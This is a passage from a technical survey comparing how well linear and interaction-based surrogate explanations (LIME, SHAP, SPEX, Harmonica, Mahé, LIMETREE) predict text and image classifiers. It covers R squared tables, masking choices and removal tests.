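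| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 370 |
| | 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 209 |
| | 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 | 150 |
| | 64–127 words | 0.66 | – | – | 0.87 | 118 |
| | 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 108 |
| | 16–31 sentences | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 96 |
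| | 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 | 79 |
| | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | 0.58 | 77 |
| | 256–511 words | 0.43 | – | – | 0.48 | 57 |
| | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | – | – | 0.55 | 36 |

On reviews of up to 63 words, pairs explain most of the variance that the linear fit misses. LIME leaves 17 per cent of the variance unexplained in the shortest group, 25 per cent in the next and 33 per cent in the third. Adding pairs reduces these figures to 4, 7 and 10 per cent. Triples can add little after that, and they make the surrogate much larger. For a 31-word review, the surrogate has 497 coefficients with pairs and 4,992 with triples.

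The first row overstates how well the larger surrogates predict, because most of its test masks had also been used for fitting. A review of 11 words has only 2,048 possible masks, and the methods were fitted on 16,128. SPEX also kept 37 per cent of all possible terms in this group, so its score of 1.00 mostly reflects how well it reproduces outputs it was fitted on. The problem is smaller for LIME, which has only about a dozen weights. From 16 words upwards, most test masks were new, and adding pairs still raised R squared from 0.75 to 0.93.

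For longer reviews, the only comparison is between first-order methods and SPEX. SPEX's lead over LIME shrinks from 0.21 at 64–127 words to 0.12 in the longest group. In that group, SPEX has only 82 terms but predicts better than a linear fit with more than a thousand, one for each word.

Most of the linear fit's error comes from interactions rather than from a shortage of masks. In ordinary least squares, estimating *n* weights from *m* random masks adds roughly *n*/*m* of the unexplained variance to the error. Even with 2,047 words and 43,008 masks, this lowers R squared by only about 0.02.

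Why SPEX itself declines with length is less clear. Its search may miss many small coefficients that together matter, and a full pairwise fit would have helped check this. There was enough data for such a fit, which has 8,129 coefficients at 127 words, against 31,488 masks, but Kang and colleagues stopped listing pairs because of the computing time.

The longest reviews may also be a weaker test than their length suggests. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Unless the text is split up, most of a 1,500-word review never reaches the classifier, and hiding words in that part has almost no effect. This might partly explain why the scores change so little between the last two review groups in the table.

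### Questions that combine several facts

Pairs help on HotpotQA too, but they leave much more of the variance unexplained. With 8–15 sentences, R squared rises from 0.38 for LIME to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. A linear explanation may well identify the right sentences, but it poorly predicts what the model would do with half of them hidden.

According to Kang and colleagues, three sentences at most are enough to answer any of the questions. If Llama's output were an AND of three sentences, a linear fit would score 0.43, adding pairs would raise the score to 0.86, and adding triples would raise it to 1. The measured scores rise much more slowly, so the output must depend on more than one set of three necessary sentences. Other sentences may repeat the same facts or distract the model, or its output may be erratic when half the text is missing. The comparison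 is rough because an AND is all or nothing, while the value function is a graded measure of probability.

SPEX is also not always the best choice. With 16–31 sentences it scores 0.67, about the same as all pairs (0.66) and below all triples (0.72), and with 32–63 sentences it scores slightly below the pairwise fit. A short list of large terms can predict worse than a complete list of small ones. Kang and colleagues suggest skipping the search when the text is short enough to list all small groups. In that case, fitting a Lasso directly to the parities usually predicts better than the Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap regressions. All three can describe the same surrogates, but their fits differ because the penalty acts on the coefficients, which depend on the coding.

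On DROP passages of 256–511 words, LIME has an R squared of 0.43 and SPEX 0.48. Both surrogates miss more than half of the variance, so neither explains the model well. The small gap shows that SPEX's 57 terms add little, but the model may still depend on many small interactions that SPEX cannot find. A difference of 0.05 is also weak evidence with about 20 passages in a group, and on passages of 128–255 words the gap was much larger, with 0.43 for LIME and 0.67 for SPEX.

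### Why LIME matches Banzhaf and SHAP falls below zero

Kang and colleagues also fitted Banzhaf values, and in 15 of the 17 groups of texts their R squared was within 0.01 of LIME's. The scores are close because almost every random mask of a long text hides about half of it, which makes LIME's closeness weights nearly equal and its regression close to the Banzhaf one. Image LIME is hardly local for the same reason. The largest exception is HotpotQA with 16–31 sentences, where LIME scores 0.39 and Banzhaf 0.49. Length cannot explain that gap, since the two methods agree on even shorter texts, but the methods also used different penalties.

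SHAP's R squared falls from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −17.31 on the longest, and is negative in six of the eight groups. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are designed to add up to the output on the full text, which is a different goal from predicting masked outputs. R squared can be split to show how this produces such low scores:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v-g)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)} - \frac{(\bar v-\bar g)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(v)}$$

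where *v̄* and *ḡ* are the average output and the average prediction over the test masks. The last term is the penalty for getting the overall level wrong. An ordinary regression avoids it by choosing its constant freely. The Shapley surrogate has to match the output with everything visible and with everything hidden, so under uniform masks its average prediction lies exactly halfway between those two outputs. If the half-hidden texts score higher or lower than that midpoint on average, the surrogate pays the penalty.

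The penalty grows with text length because every random mask of a long text hides about half the words, so the outputs vary less. Suppose all words have equal effects and the average prediction is wrong by a tenth of the difference between the outputs for the full and empty texts. This error lowers R squared by about 0.5 for a 12-word text and by 40 for a 1,000-word text.

Such a score can be a poor measure of the weights. In the task with eleven people, the Shapley weights nearly equalled the best linear ones, and almost all of the gap in R squared came from the constant term. SHAP's negative scores are a good reason not to add up its values to predict a model's output on half-hidden texts, but they don't show that it ranks words badly.

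Pair scores have the same problem if their definition gives special treatment to the full and empty texts. Faith-Shap does well on the shortest reviews, scoring 0.93 with pairs and 0.98 with triples. On the shortest HotpotQA texts, however, it scores −19.14 with pairs, −2.33 with triples and 0.73 with groups of four, while SHAP scores −1.09. Faith-Banzhaf has terms for the same groups and scores 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84, so how the pair terms were fitted mattered more on these texts than having them.

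A single very negative R squared can also dominate the mean over 20 reviews. Shapley-Taylor with triples averages −710.85 on reviews of 16–31 words, but we can infer little from that about how well it fits a typical review.

### Half-hidden texts and light edits

All of these results describe texts with about half of their features missing. For a 63-word review, the chance that a test mask hides ten words or fewer is about 1 in 60 million, so the experiment practically never tested what happens when only two words are deleted.

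LIME's 0.67 for reviews of that length could be too low or too high for light edits. As the formulas for AND and OR showed, hiding fewer words makes a linear fit better for words that only work together and worse for words that can replace one another. Reviews contain both kinds, since "never fails" needs both of its words, while "wonderful" and "superb" in the same review may each be enough.

The averages also hide differences between texts. An average of 0.67 could include some reviews at 0.9 and others at 0.4, so anyone relying on one explanation should compute R squared for that text.

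### Newer models and later tests

DistilBERT dates from 2019 and Llama-3.2-3B from 2024, and both are very small by current standards. The closest thing to a replication comes from the same research group. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested long reviews, HotpotQA and DROP again, using a method that needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX. The method fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees.

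With more masks, the linear fit's R squared levelled off while the interaction fit kept improving, as expected if the linear fit had reached its limit. Across these datasets and one of captioned images, the interaction surrogates were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful. It is unclear whether this extends the result to larger models, because the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the two question-answering datasets, but the appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues used.

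Butler and colleagues also offer a reason why pairs predict the models so well. They listed the groups of features with the largest Fourier coefficients and removed one feature from each. In more than 80 per cent of cases, on average, the smaller group was also on the list. An important triple therefore usually comes with important pairs, and a pattern like the majority rule, which has a large coefficient for the triple and none for the pairs, seems to be rare. The figure overstates this somewhat, because removing the only word from a single-word group leaves the empty group, which counts as a match whenever it is on the list.

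Thies and colleagues include 14-word film reviews and DistilBERT in their benchmark, but they measure how accurately an algorithm estimates the exact interaction scores. This doesn't show how well the scores predict the classifier, because even exact scores can predict it badly.

Linear explanations can fit larger models much worse than they fit DistilBERT. *LAMP* (2025) reports an average R squared of 0.30 for linear surrogates of Mistral Large on IMDb reviews, and 0.25 and 0.20 on two other datasets. LIME's values were similar. These values can't be compared directly with Kang and colleagues' because LAMP predicts probabilities instead of raw scores and builds its features from natural-language explanations. The output scale probably matters, since the surrogates fitted better where the model was uncertain, away from the flat ends of the probability scale.

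Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, using a modified version of the trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered incorrectly 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". An explanation limited to groups of three words could not have included this interaction. Kang and colleagues think the model may have learned the standard puzzle too well.

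Llama-3.2-3B was right only 11.8 per cent of the time on the same puzzle. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the story's last sentence, which mentions that the person has not stretched and might strain something. This is surprising, because the sentence gives one more reason not to pull the lever. But deleting it raised the model's accuracy to 20.8 per cent, as the negative weights suggested it would. Since this is only one puzzle, it is a useful illustration of the method but a weak test of it.

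Two papers from 2026 support the assumption that a few terms are enough, though they use a different kind of surrogate, a sum of AND rules and OR rules. The OR rules reduce the number of terms, because writing an OR of five words with AND rules alone takes 31 terms. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of these terms reproduced a language model's output on all masked versions of a text with very little error. That can still be a long list, since ten words form 1,024 groups and 3 per cent of those is about 31. A full pairwise surrogate for ten words has 56 coefficients.

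*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same concentration in a small set of strong interactions and sets out conditions under which it must occur. One condition is that the model does not rely on extremely large groups. Another is that its average response falls steadily as more of the input is hidden. Negation can break the second condition. In the "not bad" example, the average score falls from 1 to −1.25 when one of the two words is hidden, then rises to 0 when both are. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A model that violates them may still have few strong interactions, though this has to be measured.

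## Tests run on both text and image classifiers

The R squared values for film reviews and question answering all come from text tasks. Comparing them with values from separate image papers would be unreliable, because papers differ in how they hide features, which masks they test and how they scale the output. Two older studies avoid part of this problem by using the same procedure on both text and image classifiers. Their classifiers are now dated, mostly small text networks and convolutional image networks from the 2010s.

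### Adding groups to a linear fit one at a time

*Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced Mahé, a method that adds groups of interacting features to a linear LIME explanation. To find the groups, it trains a small neural network to imitate the classifier on altered copies of the input. It then looks for features with strong connections to the same unit in the network's first layer, where interactions are assumed to form. Keeping the linear weights fixed, it trains another small network for each group, using only that group's features, to predict the part of the classifier's output that the linear formula doesn't capture.

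In Mahé, the network for a group of features can represent any function of those features. For three words, each either hidden or shown, the function has eight values, so it covers the interactions of all three pairs as well as the triple. One "interaction" in Mahé can therefore correspond to several coefficients of a second-order or third-order surrogate.

For each model, Tsang and colleagues explained 40 randomly chosen inputs, ten times each. Each run used 5,000 altered copies of the input: 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for deciding when to stop training and 10 per cent for testing. The text model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Its sentences averaged 16 words. The image model was ResNet152, with about 30 superpixels per photograph. Tsang and colleagues tried four neighbourhood sizes for each model and cautiously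 reported results for the one on which the full version of Mahé did worst. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Classifier | Linear LIME | One group added | All groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment LSTM | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.056 ± 0.009 | 0.024 ± 0.007 |
| ResNet152 | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.05 |

The first group removes 45 per cent of the linear fit's error on text but only 12 per cent on images. All groups together remove 76 per cent on text and 36 per cent on images. These percentages are more informative than the errors because the errors depend on how much each classifier's output varies.

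The first gain on images, 0.03, is small compared with a spread of about 0.07. Tsang and colleagues do not explain what the spread measures. Since both columns cover the same photographs, the right comparison would be with the spread of the improvement from image to image, which they do not report. The gain from all groups is more convincing, though still less clear than on text.

The averages also cover only inputs where Mahé detected an interaction, at least 80 per cent of those tested for each model. The remaining inputs would gain nothing, so including them could shrink the average improvement by up to about a fifth. The effect is probably small for text, because Tsang and colleagues found at least one interaction in more than 95 per cent of the sentences they considered for a reader study.

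Individual sentences show what the added groups do. For "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the fit improved as follows:

| Explanation | R squared |
|---|---|
| Linear LIME | 0.62 |
| Adding a function of "not" and "bad" | 0.75 |
| Adding a function of "not", "bad" and "bland" | 0.92 |
| Adding a function of "film", "not", "bad" and "bland" | 0.93 |

The jump from 0.75 to 0.92 is not evidence of a three-way interaction, because "not" may interact separately with "bland" and with "bad", and a function of all three words would capture both pairs. A ten-word sentence has only 1,024 masks, so many test masks had probably appeared in training. That is a minor problem here because each added function has at most 16 values to learn.

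Tsang and colleagues checked explanations of a translation model against a known rule. French uses "cet" for "this" or "that" before masculine nouns starting with a vowel sound, so whether "cet" appears depends jointly on two English words. They measured how well a surrogate could predict whether "cet" appeared in the translation, replacing words with others of the same grammatical category instead of hiding them. For a sentence beginning "this effect", adding a single function of those two words raised R squared from 0.70 to 0.96. For "this article", R squared rose from 0.78 to 0.95. An AND of two features gives a similar rise, from 0.67 to 1. Across their test sentences, adding further groups of words after the first did not improve the fit.

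### Interactions that recur across inputs

An interaction found in one sentence could be an accident of fitting, so Tsang and colleagues checked whether the same words interacted in the same direction in other sentences. The interaction between "not" and "good" was negative in 97 per cent of 213 sentences, and the interaction between "not" and "miss" was positive in 98 per cent of 133 sentences.

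They then retrained the LSTM to reverse an interaction in a single sentence. The interaction almost always reversed in the other sentences too, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 per cent on average. This is better evidence than a good fit alone that the term describes something in the classifier. ResNet152 gave similar results when they pasted interacting regions onto 40 random backgrounds, although they warn that some of those interactions may be artefacts of how the software cut up the image.

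Their reading of the signs of individual interactions is less convincing. They treat positive interactions between "too" and "bad", and between "only" and "worse", as faults in the LSTM. But two words can interact positively and still lower the score together. If each word lowers the score by 2 and both together lower it by 3, the interaction, measured as a second difference, is +1. "Bad" and "worst" also had a positive interaction in 96 per cent of 44 sentences, as one would expect if the second negative word adds little to the first.

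### Harmonica on reviews and photographs

The second study, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), uses a more standard surrogate, Harmonica, which is the Lasso fit on parities of up to two or three features. In theory, the number of masks Harmonica needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate terms, provided the classifier's Fourier coefficients are small in total. A simpler method estimates each coefficient separately by multiplying outputs by parities and averaging. On short film reviews, this method was less accurate than Harmonica even when it used five times as many masks.

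The text tests used words as features for the short reviews in SST-2 and whole sentences as features for IMDb. The classifier was a convolutional network with 85.6 per cent accuracy, and its output was a probability. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs into 16 superpixels and explained the top class that ResNet-101 assigned to it.

The test neighbourhoods differed in how many features a mask could hide, and all masks within the limit counted equally. The table shows the narrowest neighbourhood, where masks hid at most one feature, and the widest, where they could hide any number. The figures are root-mean-square errors, so halving one cuts the mean squared error to a quarter. Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians compute their scores from the network's derivatives and do not fit masked outputs.

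| Surrogate | SST-2, one hidden | SST-2, any | IMDb, one hidden | IMDb, any | ImageNet, one hidden | ImageNet, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.242 | 0.326 |
| SHAP | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.113 | 0.287 | 0.123 | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.511 |
| Integrated Hessians (pairs) | 0.087 | 0.271 | 0.118 | 0.232 | 1.368 | 3.214 |
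| Shapley-Taylor (pairs) | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.227 |
| Faith-Shap (pairs) | 0.060 | 0.162 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.210 |
| Harmonica (pairs) | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica (triples) | 0.043 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.157 |

Harmonica with triples has the lowest error in every column. Harmonica with pairs comes second in every column except the one for photographs with at most one superpixel hidden, where SHAP and Faith-Shap do slightly better. Both of those methods match the classifier exactly on the unaltered photograph, which is one of only 17 masks in that test.

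The wide test favors Harmonica because Harmonica fits its coefficients on the same uniform masks. But Harmonica with pairs also beats LIME in all three narrow tests, where LIME's emphasis on light masking should have helped it.

### Where the figure of 31.8 comes from

Zhang and colleagues claim an error up to 31.8 times lower than that of other methods. They describe this as a comparison with Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, with at most one superpixel hidden, but the figure matches their results for Integrated Hessians. In that test, the best Harmonica variant has an error of 0.0430, compared with 1.3681 for Integrated Hessians (31.8 times as high) and 0.2322 for Integrated Gradients (5.4 times as high).

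Integrated Hessians is a very weak baseline here because its average error is above 1. If the output is a probability, as the other errors suggest, guessing 0.5 for every mask would never be off by more than 0.5.

The 0.0430 comes from Harmonica-anchor, which picks several masks at random as anchors, assigns every other mask to the nearest anchor and fits a separate formula around each anchor, instead of one formula for all the masks. With nine anchors, it has nine pairwise formulas and up to 1,233 coefficients in total for 16 superpixels. A single pairwise formula has 137, and a single formula with triples has 697. Harmonica-anchor gains accuracy by giving up consistency, as the "impossible trinity" theorem allows.

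This can be a reasonable trade, because with any number of superpixels hidden, three pairwise formulas have a lower error than one formula with triples (0.149 against 0.157) and fewer coefficients. Another version penalises differences between the formulas. On SST-2, raising the penalty increased the error from 0.081 to 0.088, still below the 0.099 of a single pairwise formula. Another variant, Harmonica-local, samples only inputs that are lightly masked, and predicts better on those inputs but worse on others.

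The ratio between LIME and Harmonica with pairs is more relevant to someone choosing between a linear and a pairwise explanation of a photograph. It is about 1.9 in both the narrow and the wide test.

### How much of the gain comes from pairs

The contribution of pairs may be even smaller than 1.9, because Harmonica also differs from LIME in its masks, weights and penalty. A version of Harmonica limited to single features would have isolated the effect of the pairs, but Zhang and colleagues did not run one on real data.

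On ImageNet, SHAP also uses one weight per superpixel but has a lower error than LIME in both tests, so LIME was not the best available linear fit. With all masks counted equally, the best linear surrogate has an error of at most 0.312, SHAP's error, and possibly much lower. Part of Harmonica's lead over LIME on photographs must therefore come from fitting the linear part better. In the wide tests on text, LIME predicts far better than SHAP, so the text results don't reveal the same problem.

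SHAP and Faith-Shap allow a closer comparison, because their definitions differ only in the pair terms. In the wide tests, adding pairs lowered the error by 24 per cent on SST-2, 55 per cent on IMDb and 33 per cent on ImageNet. Some of this reduction may come from correcting the overall level, which the linear Shapley surrogate cannot adjust. In the narrow tests, adding pairs still lowered the error on both text datasets but raised it slightly on photographs, from 0.120 to 0.124.

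The cleanest comparison is between Harmonica with pairs and Harmonica with triples, because only the allowed terms differ. In the wide tests, triples lowered the error by 7 per cent on both text datasets and by 8 per cent on photographs. In the narrow tests, they lowered it by 19 per cent on SST-2, 22 per cent on IMDb and 19 per cent on ImageNet. By this measure, triples helped about as much on photographs as on reviews. The comparison does not measure the effect of moving from single features to pairs, which usually lowers the error more.

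Zhang and colleagues also report a "truthful gap", meant to measure how accurately a surrogate recovers the Fourier coefficients of groups up to a given size. It could have helped separate the linear part from the pairs, but the published values are not usable. By definition, the gap cannot exceed the mean squared error, yet for Harmonica with pairs on ImageNet the gap is 0.66, while squaring the error of 0.169 gives about 0.03. The formula in their appendix seems to be the cause, because it squares the sum of the coefficient errors instead of summing their squares.

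The Shapley-Taylor results deserve some caution too. Zhang and colleagues report that third-order Shapley-Taylor scores gave wrong outputs in a preliminary test on a polynomial with three features. Third-order scores reproduce any function of three features exactly, so the calculation must contain a mistake. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they used the same code for the results on real classifiers.

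### Trees in place of sums

A surrogate can also represent interactions without listing them. *LIMETREE* (Sokol, 2020) replaced LIME's linear formula with a regression tree. Each split depends on whether one segment of the image is visible, and each leaf gives a predicted probability. The effect of showing a ball can therefore depend on whether a dog is visible. One tree can predict several classes, whereas LIME fits a separate formula for each.

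The experiments covered photographs and tabular data but not text. Sokol filled hidden segments with black and queried the classifier on every possible mask, which was feasible because the images had few segments. The next table gives the average squared error for the classifier's top class, with more weight on masked images close to the original. The trees had two-thirds of the maximum depth, where the maximum is one level per segment.

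| Images | Classifier | Linear LIME | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,659 images) | Inception v3 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 (9,714 images) | ResNet 56 | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 (9,665 images) | RepVGG | 0.033 | 0.006 |

The tree's error is 70 to 84 per cent lower than the linear surrogate's. This is a fairer measure of non-linearity than the Harmonica comparison, because the linear surrogate used every segment and every mask, so its error does not come from feature selection or sampling noise. The result leaves little doubt that these image classifiers combine segments in ways that a sum cannot represent.

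But the tree is also a much larger explanation. Sokol's example photograph has eight segments, so a linear surrogate has nine coefficients. A tree of depth five can have 32 leaves, and a full-depth tree has 256, one for each mask. The full-depth tree has zero error on all three datasets only because it stores every output.

In an earlier version of the experiment, on 100 ImageNet photographs, trees matched LIME's error at a depth of at most a third of the number of segments. With eight segments, that means two or three levels and at most eight leaves, so the tree contains about as many numbers as the linear formula. The two kinds of surrogate may therefore be about equally accurate at equal size, with the tree's advantage coming from the fact that it can be made deeper.

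Sokol did not test a pairwise surrogate, which for eight segments has 37 coefficients, close to the size of the depth-five tree. It is hard to guess which would predict better. A tree suits a classifier that depends on a few segments in a strict order of importance, while a pairwise surrogate suits one that adds up many small effects, which a tree can only approximate by repeating the same split on many branches.

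### Whether images need interactions less than text

Mahé's results suggest that they do, since adding groups removed 76 per cent of the error for sentences and 36 per cent for photographs. But the photographs had twice as many features as the sentences, and Mahé's search may have missed more of their interactions. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that the search is not guaranteed to find the right ones. Harmonica's gain from triples was almost the same on both kinds of input.

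Other studies also don't show that classifiers are closer to linear on images than on text. LIME's R squared was lower on the small colour photographs tested by Gaudel and colleagues than on film reviews of most lengths tested by Kang and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the neighbourhoods differed. Butler and colleagues found that interaction surrogates were more faithful than linear ones for captioned images too.

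How an image is divided into segments, and how those segments are hidden, can affect the error as much as whether the classifier takes text or images. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with other networks, other segmentations and other fills for the hidden segments. The errors below are for images with any number of segments hidden.

| Image test | LIME | Harmonica, pairs | Harmonica, triples | Reduction from triples |
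|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, 16 superpixels | 0.3261 | 0.1693 | 0.1566 | 8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.2578 | 0.1414 | 0.1319 | 7% |
| VGG16 | 0.2664 | 0.1368 | 0.1289 | 6% |
| 10 superpixels | 0.3051 | 0.1420 | 0.1183 | 17% |
| Average-colour fill | 0.2520 | 0.1304 | 0.1156 | 11% |
| Blurred fill | 0.0394 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 2% |
| MS-COCO object segments | 0.2479 | 0.0367 | 0.0244 | 34% |

The gain from triples barely changes with the network, but it varies between 2 and 34 per cent depending on the segments or the fill. This variation is much larger than the difference in gain between reviews and photographs.

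Part of the segment effect arises because a surrogate with fewer segments has more coefficients relative to the number of masks it must fit. With 16 superpixels, a surrogate with triples has 697 coefficients for 65,536 masks, or about 1 per cent. With 10 superpixels, it has 176 coefficients for 1,024 masks, or 17 per cent. The errors on the MS-COCO images barely change once masks can hide more than four segments, so these images probably had even fewer segments. With four segments, a surrogate with triples has 15 coefficients for 16 masks and is almost certain to fit well. The low errors on object segments are therefore weak evidence that whole objects combine more simply than superpixels do.

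What each segment contains also affects how well a linear explanation fits. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog whenever at least one half of its head is visible. If the software cuts the head into two superpixels, the classifier is an OR of two features, and a linear fit has an R squared of 2/3. If the head is a single superpixel, a linear fit is perfect. The classifier is the same, but the interaction is now inside one feature, so no explanation can show the reader that either half would have been enough.

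Text requires the same choice, between words and sentences, but word boundaries carry meaning. Superpixels follow colour, so they may split an object or join part of it to the background. On Telnoff and colleagues' scanned documents, changing only the regions altered LIME's fit. Some of the interactions Mahé and Harmonica found in photographs may likewise reflect how the software divided the image.

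The effect of the fill is harder to interpret. LIME's error with a blurred fill is less than a sixth of its error with the average colour. A blurred patch keeps its rough shape and colours, so hiding a patch this way probably changes the classifier's output much less, which leaves every surrogate less variation to predict. Zhang and colleagues report errors without the variance of the output, so it is impossible to tell whether the linear fit also explains a larger share of that variance. With the blurred fill, pairs still lower the error by 43 per cent relative to LIME, close to the 48 per cent with the average colour, but the gain from triples nearly disappears.

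One possible reason is that flat patches create interactions of their own. Two neighbouring patches of uniform colour form a single large shape that was not in the photograph, and the classifier may respond to it. Blurred patches would do this less. Some of the non-linearity that Sokol's trees captured may also come from the patches, since black patches are at least as unnatural as grey ones. A test would fit single features, pairs and triples with the same regression under several fills and report R squared for each. Kang and colleagues compared these orders of interaction for text, but Tsang, Zhang and Sokol did not do so for photographs.

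## What happens when the named features are removed

Most of the R squared values so far come from masks that hide about half of the features. Someone reading an explanation is more likely to hide only the few words or regions the explanation lists and see whether the prediction changes. Removal tests do this systematically. A deletion test hides the highest-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, running the classifier each time. A faster fall in the output indicates a better explanation. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores features in the same order, so a faster rise is better. The area between the two curves combines both tests in one number.

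### Why a ranking can fail

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a score of 1 if "wonderful" or "superb" is visible, plus 0.2 each for "brisk" and "funny". The full review scores 1.4. Hiding either "wonderful" or "superb" alone doesn't change the score, but hiding both lowers it to 0.4. The table shows how far the score falls when we hide the words named in each explanation.

| Words hidden | Linear fit, half the words visible | Linear fit, 90 per cent visible | Fit with pair terms |
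|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With half the words visible, "wonderful" and "superb" each get a weight of 0.5 and rank highest. Their weights drop to 0.1 when 90 per cent of the words are visible, so "brisk" and "funny" rank highest and the explanation does poorly on the deletion test. LIME's default text masks give each word of such a pair a weight of about 0.37 in a long text, so LIME would rank these four words correctly for every test except one that hides a single word.

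No ranking can match the last column, because the best single word to hide is "brisk" or "funny", but the best two are "wonderful" and "superb". Hiding words in ranked order only adds to the words already hidden, while a surrogate with pair terms can give a new set for each number of words.

Rankings can also fail when words affect the score only in combination. Suppose one pair of words adds 1 to the score only when both are visible, and another pair adds 0.9 under the same condition. Under uniform masks, the linear weights are 0.5 for each word in the first pair and 0.45 for each word in the second. Hiding the top two words lowers the score by only 1, because hiding either one already removes the first pair's contribution. Hiding one word from each pair would lower it by 1.9.

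### What a removal score measures

A removal test measures only which features an explanation selects. Multiplying every weight by ten would ruin the surrogate's R squared but leave the selection unchanged. A linear surrogate with a modest R squared can also get a perfect deletion score. For a classifier that outputs 1 only when three particular words are all present in a longer text, the linear fit has an R squared of only 0.43, but it ranks those three words first, and hiding any one of them changes the output to 0. A good removal score is therefore evidence that the explanation found influential features, but weak evidence that it can predict the output for other masks.

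The result also depends on what replaces the removed features. Filling a patch of even blue sky with its average colour barely changes it, so LIME can give the patch a weight near zero even if the classifier relies on it. A deletion test with the same fill would miss this mistake because it barely changes the patch either. Using the same fill also favours surrogates fitted to masked inputs over methods based on the network's derivatives, since only the surrogates have been fitted to the fill's side effects.

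### Removal tests on language models

Kang and colleagues let each surrogate choose which features to hide. For a given number *r*, it picks the *r* features whose removal it predicts will change the output most. The score is the change that follows when the model runs on that mask, *z*\*, relative to the original output:

$$\text{Rem}(r) = \frac{|v(\text{all visible}) - v(z^*)|}{|v(\text{all visible})|}$$

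For a linear surrogate, the best features to choose are those with the largest weights. If the surrogate includes interactions, finding the best set requires a search, because the effect of hiding one feature depends on which others are hidden. Butler and colleagues rewrite the surrogate as a sum of AND rules. They give each rule a yes-or-no variable that must be "yes" exactly when all the rule's features are visible, then use integer programming to find the best set.

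On film reviews, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods. It did better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA texts with 32–63 features, and better than all the first-order methods on longer texts, where listing all pairs took too long. Kang and colleagues find this notable because they designed SPEX to predict the output on all masks rather than to find a few influential features.

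The HotpotQA result also shows that removal scores and R squared can rank methods differently. For texts of 32–63 sentences, SPEX had a slightly lower R squared than the pairwise fit (0.57 against 0.59), but it identified more influential sentences. R squared averages over thousands of random masks, while a removal score depends on the few masks selected using the surrogate.

Butler and colleagues ran the same test with fewer masks on long reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned images. Their first-order baseline, a linear surrogate fitted with the Lasso on uniform masks, is close to LIME, so the comparison is more relevant to LIME than one with derivative-based methods. On all four datasets, their tree-based method, ProxySPEX, found features with more influence on the output than those the linear surrogate found. They put the difference at more than 20 per cent.

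SPEX beat the linear surrogate only on film reviews. Butler and colleagues attribute its failure on the other three datasets to a lack of masks. For a text of 64 sentences, they used 3,072 masks, a ninth of the number Kang and colleagues used at that length. Searching for the set with the largest predicted effect may add to the problem, because it tends to find sets whose predicted effect is too large. When there are few masks, a well-estimated linear ranking can be a better guide to which features to remove.

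Butler and colleagues also used the surrogates to decide which parts of a language model to keep. The features were 96 attention heads, components that move information between words, in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The output was accuracy on 120 history questions, which they measured with 5,000 random subsets of heads switched on. They then tested the chosen subsets on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than the linear surrogate's in early, middle and late layers, and also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets. Testing on new questions is stricter than hiding words in the text being explained, but with 111 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

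### Pairs of words and image patches

The model CLIP converts images and captions into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It can classify a photograph into categories it was never specifically trained on by choosing the category whose caption is most similar to the photograph. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIxLIP, which explains the similarity between one image and one caption. FIxLIP does not directly explain the choice between categories. For example, a patch of fur might raise the similarity to both "dog" and "wolf" without helping the model tell them apart.

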